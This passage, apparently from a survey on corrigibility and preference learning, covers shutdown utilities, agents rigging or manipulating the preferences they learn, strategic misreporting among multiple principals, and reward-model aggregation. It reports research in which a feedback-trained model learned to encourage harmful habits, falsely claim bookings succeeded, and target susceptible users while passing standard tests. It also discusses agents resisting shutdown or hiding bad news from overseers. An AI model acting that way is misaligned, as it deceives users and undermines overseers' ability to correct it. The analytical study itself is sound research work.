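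Any finite bonus for obeying can be too small. Suppose Rob gets 100 for obeying and 40 for each trip he books. If Alice tells him to shut down with one trip left to book, he obeys. With three trips left, ignoring her is worth 120, so he carries on. A larger bonus would only raise the number of trips at which he disobeys. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 40 is no greater than infinity plus 10, so Rob would have no reason to prefer a good trip to a bad one.

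Their solution is a *lexicographic* utility, which compares options as a dictionary orders words. Each option gets two scores, one for obedience and one for the task, and the agent compares task scores only when options tie on obedience. After an order to shut down, obeying scores (1, 0) and booking a million trips scores (0, 40,000,000), so Rob shuts down. If Alice wants him to continue, every trip he might book scores 1 for obedience, and he picks the one with the highest task score. Such a utility is *non-Archimedean*, meaning here that no number of gains on the task can outweigh a gain in obedience.

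The priority on obedience applies only once Alice has given an order. Rob gets the full obedience score whether he obeys an order to stop or continues because she never gave one, but he books more trips if he continues. The task score therefore gives him a reason to keep her from giving the order, perhaps by hiding bad news. A solution to the shutdown problem must prevent this too.

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses this gap with more layers. It ranks obedience first, followed by keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and finally the task. Each layer above the task has a finite weight large enough to outweigh all the layers below it. This avoids the problem with Rob's trips because the reward for the task has an upper limit. If Rob could never get more than 1,000 from all his trips together, a bonus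 of 1,001 for obeying would always be enough. However, the designer would have to know the limit in advance.

### Tiny risks

An absolute priority can stop an agent from acting if every action carries some risk of violating that priority. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else. The robot will refuse to drive out for a coffee, because driving always carries some chance of killing someone. They think an order to shut down is easier to handle, because its meaning is clear and people can prepare for the consequences. An airline, for example, has a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot.

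That deals with the danger of stopping, but an agent may also be unsure whether it can obey. Suppose booking a trip has a one-in-a-billion chance of making Rob's software freeze and miss an order to shut down, while sitting idle has no such risk. If he ranks options first by how likely he is to obey a shutdown order, he will never book anything. He might also spend all his time checking that his switch still works.

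If a designer told Rob to ignore risks below one in a million, he could take a million separate actions at just under that level, and the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%. If the designer instead gave obedience a finite weight, Rob would accept a risk of disobedience up to the gain on the task divided by that weight. With obedience worth 1,001 and a trip worth 40, he would accept a risk of about 4%, which seems far too high. Raising the weight to a million would reduce this to 0.004%. Finite weights therefore avoid paralysis, but the designer has to decide how much risk of disobedience to accept.

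Neutral agents avoid this kind of paralysis because they do not try to make shutdown more or less likely. But they also have no reason to keep their work from damaging the shutdown switch.

### Adding preference learning

Both designs leave room for an agent that learns what people want. Benavoli and colleagues put the assistance game in the lower layer. Rob would stay uncertain about which hotel Alice likes and would ask her when the answer was worth having, but he would not apply the same reasoning to an order to shut down. They assume that people make errors about the task but not about shutdown, because the order is simple enough to get right. The toddler in the self-driving car is a counterexample, so someone has to decide whose orders count.

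A POST agent could learn Alice's preferences between trajectories of equal length. The plan behind fully updated deference is to delay shutdown and study her first. A POST agent would have less reason to do this, because it would not give anything up for a longer life in which to use what it learned. It could still resist shutdown if it expected to learn much more by resisting than by complying and happening to survive, as in the example of the agent that expected to be powerful.

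Neutrality also does not make the agent help with its own shutdown. Thornley notes that a neutral agent will not give anything up to cause shutdown or to avoid it. Neutrality is enough if Alice can cut the power herself. But if Rob has to save his work and run a command to switch himself off, neutrality gives him no reason to make the effort. He would need to have learned that Alice wants him to, or to rank obedience above the task.

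## Keeping the agent from changing the preferences it is learning

An agent can accept every correction and still change what people want from it. Neth notes that an off switch does not solve this problem, because an assistant may have an incentive to change a person's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

In the first hotel example, Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, and asking her is worth 18. Suppose he can first praise expensive hotels until she values any such room 20 units more. The booking is now worth between −20 and 80 to her. She will approve it 80% of the time, and the bookings she approves will be worth 40 on average. Praising and then asking is therefore worth 32 by her new preferences, but only 16 by her original ones, because she now approves some hotels she would have refused before. If Rob's objective is to satisfy whatever preferences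 she ends up with, he will praise the hotels, ask her permission and obey her answer.

In an assistance game, the robot can't change the preferences it is learning, because the human's preferences, θ, are set at random before play begins. Systems that learn from people's answers, ratings and clicks lack this protection if they can affect those signals and treat the result as their objective.

### Choosing whom to ask

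An agent can also steer what it learns without changing anyone's mind. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while they pursue it. In its main example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so a child who aims to be a banker gets 10 and one who aims to be a doctor gets 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so it asks the mother. It learns nothing from her answer and has chosen its own objective by choosing which parent to ask.

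Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. An agent that follows policy π expects

V(π) = Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | π) · Σ<sub>R</sub> P(R | h) · R(h)

The policy affects both what the agent achieves and which reward function scores it. The agent can therefore raise V by doing better or by bringing about a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

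A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy makes no difference to the average reward function it expects to learn:

Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | π) · Σ<sub>R</sub> P(R | h) · R

It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, μ, which the agent can discover but not change:

P(R | h) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The child's way of learning can meet both conditions, one or neither, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

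| What the child believes | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will say "banker", he will say "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |

If the parents would give the same answer, facts about the world already determine the right career, and the child only has to find out what it is. If their answers are independent, the child can't expect to gain by choosing which parent to ask, but whenever the answers would differ, that choice still determines which career becomes the right one.

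Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. As a partial converse, Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a larger set of possible environments, that leads to the same best behaviour. This doesn't make the behaviour desirable, since the uninfluenceable process's reward functions may be strange mixtures that nobody intended.

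Riggable processes can lead to choices that are worse by every standard the agent might adopt. If asking the mother takes 1 unit off the child's total, whichever career is right, the child still asks her because that gives a total of 9 instead of 1. Yet asking the father would have been better for both a future banker and a future doctor.

A riggable agent may also refuse to ask. In an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, a simple agent moved around a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. But until it asked, its objective was an even mixture of the two careers, so going straight for the money was worth 4.9. Asking would have left it with less than 1, so it learned not to ask.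 The theorem that information is never harmful does not apply, because it assumes that learning leaves the agent's utility function unchanged.

### When people really do change

In the cases so far, there was a right answer that the agent could distort. But people's preferences often change, and it is unclear which ones the agent should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

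Carroll and colleagues let a person's preferences, written θ, change during the interaction. They use θ to cover everything that affects how the person judges what happens, including beliefs and emotions. The function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next state and preferences, given the current ones and the AI's action. They assume that the AI knows all of the person's possible reward functions and how they change. The difficulty remains even then, so better preference learning can't remove it.

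Carroll and colleagues' clearest case involves Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. At first he rates being shown one at −100, but once he believes in them, he rates it at 100. If the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories and adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

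Having the system plan less far ahead would protect Bob, but it makes other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, more attractive. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system has a reason to avoid it only if it plans far enough ahead to account for that loss.

A version of Alice's case with invented scores shows how much depends on whose judgment counts. Rob can choose among three policies. Ordering only healthy food leaves Alice's preferences as they are. Reassuring her that fast food is harmless makes her stop worrying. Explaining the risks leaves her well informed, and Rob then orders whatever she picks.

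| Rob's policy | Alice as she is now | Alice once reassured | Alice once informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only healthy food | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reassure her and order fast food | −8 | 10 | −5 |
| Explain and let her pick | 4 | 4 | 7 |

If we judge the policies by her earlier preferences, Rob should order only healthy food. If we judge each policy by the preferences it leaves her with, the scores are 6, 10 and 7, so he should reassure her. If we judge them by what she would want on reflection, knowing the facts, he should explain.

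Each standard has its own failures. One based on later preferences rewards Rob for changing what people want so that they end up satisfied. One based on earlier preferences can trap people. An AI that first met Bob after his conversion would keep him a conspiracy theorist, and would pull him back if he recovered. Earlier preferences can also make people miserable, as in a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves the ambition will push him into that life and keep him there. Reflective preferences avoid some of these results, but somebody has to decide what counts as proper reflection.

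*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh a person's past, present and future values together. If Rob gives equal weight to Alice's present preferences and the ones she would have once reassured, the policies score 3.5, 1 and 4, so he explains. If he gives the reassured Alice's preferences more than two-thirds of the weight, he reassures her. These weights are meaningful only because the example puts both sets of scores on the same scale. The preferences of two versions of Alice don't come with a common unit, just as two hypotheses about her preferences don't.

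### What training on user feedback does

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to exploit the people who rate it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
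|---|---|---|
| User tempted by a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking that fails unseen | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| User unsure about trying something harmful | Having tried it | To leave out the risks |
| Political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Another language model judged most of the conversations. In the third situation, the researchers could also count how often the simulated user went ahead with the harmful act, a direct measure of influence. The model behaved well in most cases before training, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

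The behaviour also appeared when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and gave everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original. Adding safety training data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some situations, but in the booking task the model replaced its lies with questions about whether the user really wanted to travel.

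These results show what such training can produce, but they don't measure how often it does so in practice. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call the third situation unrealistic. Most of the tests also concern influence over ratings and single decisions rather than lasting changes in what someone wants.

Meta has trained a model on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts when a user of the Meta AI chatbot will mark a reply with a heart. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, giving this prediction a different weight in each, and tested each version on at least a million live prompts. The version with a moderate weight received 9.7% more hearts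 than the one that ignored them, and the version with a high weight received 28% more. The models became more "bubbly", and over-optimisation led to replies that ended "Bye! Sending Love!". Scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

Users may give an answer a heart because it was better or only because it was more flattering, and the test did not measure whether their preferences changed. The test does show that a company can raise approval on a large scale while other measures of quality get worse.

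*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of harmful influence. One such sign was a user handing moral or other value judgments over to the assistant. The most common severe risk, that the user would form distorted beliefs about reality, arose in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Milder cases were more frequent, especially in conversations about relationships. Some users sent messages the assistant had written and later expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a single transcript seldom shows what a person valued before the conversation or did afterwards.

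In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on such ratings would therefore tend to reinforce the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may also reflect a real wish to defer to someone else.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, is the best-studied form of this behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 11 models that sided with whichever party was the user in 48% of moral conflicts. By agreeing, an assistant can strengthen views it hasn't examined. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), the attitudes of people who talked to sycophantic systems in experiments became more extreme and more certain. These people also rated the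 systems more highly and were more willing to use them again.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found only weak support in three collections of human judgments for the common explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators prefer flattery. They took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points, and was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For mistaken moral claims, however, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and −2.3 in a collection designed to study diverse values.

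Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. Models that had only learned to follow instructions from examples already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, though one model's agreement with users' opinions rose by 13.9 points between the instruction stage and its final release. These findings make it unlikely that the pursuit of approval explains most sycophancy in such models. They don't contradict Williams and colleagues, who trained models directly on ratings that rewarded harmful replies.

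Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This complicates preference learning, because an assistant needs information about users to serve them well.

### Learning from what the agent did not cause

One remedy is to define the agent's objective by something it can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change its objective. An agent told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour can write that reward itself. An agent told to maximise the reward the envelope *would* have contained if nobody had switched the agent on is also safe, because nothing it writes now is evidence of what that reward would have been.

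Any learning process can become uninfluenceable in this way. In the grid experiment, the researchers gave one agent the fixed rule that the right career was whatever the mother would have said if asked, and scored both agents by it:

| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent | Agent with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Independent | 2.45 | 5.0 |
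| Always the same | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The comparison favors the second agent because it uses that agent's own rule as the standard. The experiment shows that a fixed rule removes an agent's incentive to avoid questions or seek out the answers it prefers, but someone still has to choose the right rule. A designer would also have to define "asking" and "mother" precisely enough that the agent couldn't satisfy the definitions in an unintended way.

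Preventing rigging also conflicts with corrigibility. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If Alice can rewrite Rob's objective at any time, Rob can gain by influencing what she writes. If she can't, he has no reason to manipulate her over it, but any mistake in the original rule is permanent.

Carroll and colleagues consider a similar remedy for people whose preferences change, judging the agent by the preferences a person would have developed without it. This would stop an AI from converting Bob for the sake of his later approval. It would not help the unhappy poet, who had his ambition before the assistant arrived. It also gives the agent no credit for helping the person develop better than they would have alone.

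### Limiting influence without forbidding advice

Designers can instead limit how much the agent changes people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", which caps how far and how fast a person's preferences may move away from where they would be under some baseline policy. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, Rob would shift Alice's preferences by 0 if he ordered healthy food, by 0.4 if he explained the risks and by 0.8 if he reassured her. If he judges policies by the preferences she ends up with but may not shift them by more than 0.5, he can't reassure her, so he explains the risks.

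A penalty proportional to the shift works less well here. If Rob loses λ points per unit of shift, the policies score 6 for healthy food, 10 − 0.8λ for reassurance and 7 − 0.4λ for explaining. He reassures her if λ is below 5 and orders only healthy food if it is above 5. No value of λ makes him explain, because the explanation also changes her mind and so is penalized too. The cap, meanwhile, gives the right answer only because the explanation happened to shift her less than reassurance did. If the explanation shifted her by 0.8 and reassurance by 0.4, Rob would have to keep the facts from her under the cap but could still reassure her.

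The main objection to treating influence as a harm in itself is that teachers, therapists and advisers fail if they never change anyone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's case can look desirable if the story changes but the rewards stay the same. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons, which a child hates at first but is later glad of, many people would want the AI to persist. A designer therefore can't tell from the rewards alone which influence is acceptable.

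Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the agent's policy to the agent doing nothing. If doing nothing scores 0 for each version of Alice, this rules out reassuring her and allows the other two policies. Under this rule the agent leaves Bob alone, but the rule would also forbid the piano lessons. It is very cautious because it gives a veto to every version of a person that the agent could bring about, including versions that only manipulation would produce.

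A designer could consider how a change in preferences comes about as well as how large it is. Sharma and colleagues ask whether the person's beliefs are accurate and whether her judgments and actions reflect her own values. They do not count a change in behaviour, or a decision to defer, as harmful in itself. By this test, explaining the risks of fast food is acceptable and false reassurance is not, even if both shift her preferences equally. Alice may also have preferences about how she is influenced, and could tell Rob that she welcomes arguments but not flattery. Carroll and colleagues' model does not explicitly represent such preferences, and they suggest adding them. Rob would have to learn these preferences from Alice too, so he could also try to influence them. If she stated them before he began and could not change them afterwards, they would be protected from his persuasion, but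 she would be bound to what she thought before she had any experience of his help.

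## Serving several people who want different things

In an ordinary assistance game, a person gains nothing by misleading the robot, because both want the same result. This is no longer true when a robot serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) defines a game in which each of N people has her own reward function R<sub>i</sub>, which the robot does not know at first. The robot tries to maximise a combination of these functions, W(R<sub>1</sub>, …, R<sub>N</sub>), while each person tries to maximise only her own. Someone therefore has to choose the combination, and the robot has to learn the rewards from people who may have a reason to mislead it.

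### How much each person counts

Suppose Rob controls the thermostat in an office that Alice shares with Ben. Alice likes 20 degrees and Ben likes 24. At temperature t, Alice's discomfort is (t − 20)² and Ben's is k(t − 24)², where k is how much a given deviation bothers Ben compared with Alice. If Rob wants to minimise their total discomfort, he should set the thermostat to

t = (20 + 24k) / (1 + k)

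This gives 22 degrees when k is 1 and 23 when k is 3. If Rob instead minimises the discomfort of whoever is worse off, he should choose 22 degrees when k is 1 and about 22.5 when k is 3. But Rob can't learn k by watching Ben's choices. This is the scale problem again, but between people instead of hypotheses.

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, Rob has to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), Rob and all the people must follow expected utility theory, the people must share the same beliefs, and Rob must prefer one option to another whenever everybody else does. The theorem does not set the weights. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, because an impartial judge should think herself equally likely to be any of the people. But equal weights have no meaning without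 a common unit of utility. Fickinger and colleagues choose one by assuming that each person's rewards over all the options add up to 1. Like normalising between hypotheses, this ignores how much each person has at stake.

Rob also needs to know whose permission to ask. Suppose moving a meeting would be worth 10 to Ben and −30 to Alice. If Rob asks only Ben, Ben will approve, and the total will fall by 20. Requiring both to approve avoids this mistake, but then Alice could block a change that would be worth 30 to Ben and −1 to her. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover either case, because Alice and Ben each judge by their own preferences, not the total.

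### Exaggerating to move an average

Suppose Rob asks Alice and Ben for their ideal temperatures, accepts any answer from 16 to 28, and sets the thermostat to the average.

| Alice reports | Ben reports | Rob sets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 22 |
| 20 | 28 | 24 |
| 16 | 28 | 22 |

If Alice is honest, Ben can get exactly what he wants by reporting 28. Alice can then report 16, which brings the temperature back to 22, and neither can do better by changing their report. Rob learns much less about what they want than from honest reports. If their ideal temperatures were 17 and 23, honest reports would give 20 degrees, but they would still report 16 and 28 and get 22.

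Using the median solves this problem when there are three or more reports. Suppose a third colleague, Chloe, wants 21 degrees. The median of 20, 21 and 24 is 21, and it stays at 21 if Ben reports 28. Ben can move it only by reporting less than 21, which would make the office colder. In general, a false report either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from what the person wants. With an even number of reports, Rob must pick one of the two middle values, because averaging them would again give people a reason to exaggerate. For Alice and Ben alone, a designer could add a fixed third report of 22.

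The median ignores how strongly people feel. It also guarantees that nobody can gain by misreporting only if everyone has *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each person likes the temperature less the further it moves from her ideal in either direction. Suppose Ben likes 24 best but prefers 19 with the window open to 22 with it closed. If the others report 19 and 22 and Ben honestly reports 24, the median is 22. If he reports 16 instead, the median is 19, which he prefers.

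### Why there is no general cure

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that this problem has no general solution. A procedure is *straightforward* if everyone always has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. If at least three outcomes are possible and people may have any preferences, the only straightforward procedure is to let one person decide. In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to procedures that use chance. Rob could toss a coin to decide whether to give Alice or Ben exactly what they ask for. Neither would have a reason to lie, but Rob would never choose the compromise of 22.

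The theorem doesn't apply to the median because that method limits which preferences people may have. Charging people for the effects of their reports on others also avoids the theorem. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) reject both approaches for their setting, because people's preferences in real tasks often have several peaks and because the researchers don't want the robot to handle payments. They also show that a person can quickly compute how best to mislead one common method of learning from demonstrations, so we can't count on difficulty to prevent manipulation.

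Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove similar results for training on human comparisons. In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can make one existing method learn an almost worthless policy by exaggerating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody. But any method that gives k annotators no reason to lie achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. By Gibbard's theorem, such a method either follows one annotator, whom all the others may oppose, or considers only two options, which may both be nearly worthless.

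Their method estimates how much each annotator values each feature of an answer, then takes the median for each feature, allowing for errors in the estimates. Annotators can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on this gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator, so four times as many comparisons would halve it. To avoid the 1/k limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues have to assume that the system can vary each feature independently. This may be unrealistic for text, since a more detailed answer is usually also longer.

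### Making people live with their own choices

Fickinger and colleagues suggest learning from people while they do some of the work themselves. A person who behaves misleadingly then has to live with the results. She tries to maximise

b · R<sub>i</sub>(her own actions) + E[R<sub>i</sub>(the robot's actions)]

where b is how much her own actions matter to her compared with the robot's. Let M be the largest possible reward and g the smallest amount by which anyone's best choice beats their next best. By misleading the robot, she loses at least b · g and gains at most M. Nobody has a reason to mislead it if

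b > M / g

If all rewards are whole numbers, g is at least 1, so b > M is enough. Fickinger and colleagues call a game *collegial* if it leaves enough of the work to people.

In the thermostat example, suppose Alice and Ben each spend some days alone in the office, and Rob later sets the shared temperature to the average of what they chose. Ben loses 1 unit of comfort a day for each degree away from 24. If he sets the thermostat to 28 when he is alone, he loses 4 units each day. He then gains 2 units for each day he shares the office with Alice, assuming she was honest. He will exaggerate only if there are more than twice as many shared days as days alone, so a b of 1/2 is enough to keep him honest. The general condition is much stricter because it covers any rule Rob might use. If we score comfort from 0 to 8, it requires b to be more than 8.

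The earlier paper examines a simpler *bandit* setting, named after slot machines. Each of several options gives each person a fixed reward, which she knows and the robot does not. In each round, the robot either picks an option or lets one of the people pick. It sees what she picks but not how much she likes it. With one person who always picks her favourite, the robot can copy her and make no mistakes. With two people this can fail even if both are honest. Suppose their rewards are:

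| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The robot sees the first person choose option 1 and the second choose option 3, so it has no evidence that option 2 is the best compromise. If it settles on either person's favourite, it loses 0.1 in every later round.

Lying is unattractive in this setting because the first person loses at least 0.2 each time she picks something other than her favourite. If the robot will make only one choice afterwards, she can gain at most 0.6 from misleading it, so more than three misleading picks can't be worthwhile. If the robot goes by her most frequent pick, seven turns are enough, because she would have to mislead it at least four times to change the result.

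Even a single meaningful choice helps. Suppose three people vote on three options, the robot breaks ties at random, and one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One of the other two has voted for her second choice and the other for her third.

| | Only the result matters to her | Her own choice matters equally |
|---|---|---|
| She picks her favourite | 0.33 | 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 |
| She picks her second choice | 0.40 | 0.4 + 0.40 = 0.80 |

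She should vote insincerely in the first case but not in the second. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a voter would have a reason to be insincere in the first case for a third of all the ways to divide one unit of reward among three options, and in the second case for a ninth of them.

The robot can learn more than people's favourites by letting each option a person chooses take effect only the first time she chooses it, so that she moves on to her next favourite. The robot then achieves welfare within a factor of roughly √(m log m) of the best possible, where m is the number of options.

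These results suit a robot that learns from people's ordinary work. They help less if a short period of learning determines what the robot does for years, because b is then very small. In one of Fickinger and colleagues' simulations, a dishonest demonstrator had a reason to be honest only when b was above about 100.

They also discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than a day. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments have consequences. This is probably true, but people at work also hide real preferences that might embarrass them, so a penalty for misleading behaviour makes people more honest only if it doesn't also punish them for telling the truth.

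### What a reward model learns from a crowd

Annotators who compare answers for a language model are rarely affected by the answers they choose, so they have little of this incentive to be honest. Even when they are honest, pooling their comparisons can distort what the model learns. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made each comparison and what standard they used.

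In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. It asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of its customers are well off and would rather read something else. Suppose reading about the grant is worth −1 to 80% of them and 20 to the other 20%. The average is 3.2, but customers reject the information in four comparisons out of five, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out.

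Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to unlimited pooled comparisons with the Boltzmann rule ranks answers by their Borda count. Here, this is the average probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to another one. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a direct answer to a cautious one. Now add a badly worded version of the cautious answer, which everyone ranks just below the original:

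| | Beats direct | Beats cautious | Beats badly worded | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Badly worded | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The reward model now scores the cautious answer highest, although most annotators prefer the direct one to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

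Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that near-copies of an answer can also change the scores. Language models produce many paraphrases, so how often an answer happens to appear in the data can affect its score. One remedy gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but the designer then has to decide what counts as close. The paper also describes a proof that a reward model with a limited number of features can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

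Borda count can be a good rule because it favours answers that most people find acceptable and limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. Limiting that influence hurts the low-income students, but it could protect everyone else from a few fanatics. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utilities from these comparisons, however much data it has, so a designer who wants to maximise average utility instead can't reliably do so from them.

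When annotators split 50–50 between two options, they may not care which is chosen, or they may form two camps with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison from each annotator isn't enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, but that two are enough under mild conditions. For example, if people answer the same question twice, those who don't care will often contradict themselves, while those in the two camps will not.

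Halpern and colleagues also describe how much welfare we can lose by using only one comparison per annotator. Let η (eta) measure how reliably annotators choose what they prefer, with each person's rewards between 0 and 1. In the worst case, when η is large, the best policy has at least about η times the welfare of the policy that standard reward learning finds, and this factor may grow as fast as η². No rule can guarantee a factor below about η/2. The loss is greater when annotators are more reliable because someone who never makes mistakes shows only which answer she prefers, not how strongly.

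*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the η/2 limit. It looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy, without using a reward model. In the example above, it would choose the direct answer. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would give each answer some of the time. It would still leave out the Pell Grant, since 80% of customers prefer the answer without it. So even the rule with the best worst-case guarantee can fail a minority with a lot at stake.

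### Keeping disagreement in the model

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model's input didn't include which criterion was used. In one version of the method, the content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. The drop shows that something missing from the model's input was affecting the judgments.

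The next test measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. The cautious versions score each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, first version | 30.5% | 68.4% |
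| The same, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Range of scores, second version | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range made the results worse until the researchers also used it cautiously. Another difficulty is that comparisons alone don't determine these ranges. For example, doubling every average score and every spread in the first version would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) sets the scale by adding coarse ratings of quality.

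Other methods learn a separate reward for each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does this by combining a few shared reward functions, with weights for each annotator that add up to 1. Suppose one function scores an answer 0.9 for helpfulness and another scores it 0.2 for caution. The answer's reward would be 0.69 for someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.34 for someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Members of a simulated jury are then chosen from the annotators' models. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) also learns shared directions of preference and adapts to individual users, but it doesn't need to know which annotator made which comparison.

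Making everyone's weights add up to 1 also hides how strongly each person cares. *MixDPO* (2026) criticises earlier pluralistic methods for generally assuming that everyone's preferences are equally strong. It models differences in strength as well as direction, which can improve predictions but doesn't solve the scale problem.

Learning each person's reward is most useful when each person can have a different answer. A chatbot can tell one student about the Pell Grant and another about scholarships for musicians. But an office has only one temperature, so Rob still needs a rule for combining the rewards he has learned. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns of a related problem in training, where a method can take account of diverse preferences and still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

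### Following norms instead of adding up preferences

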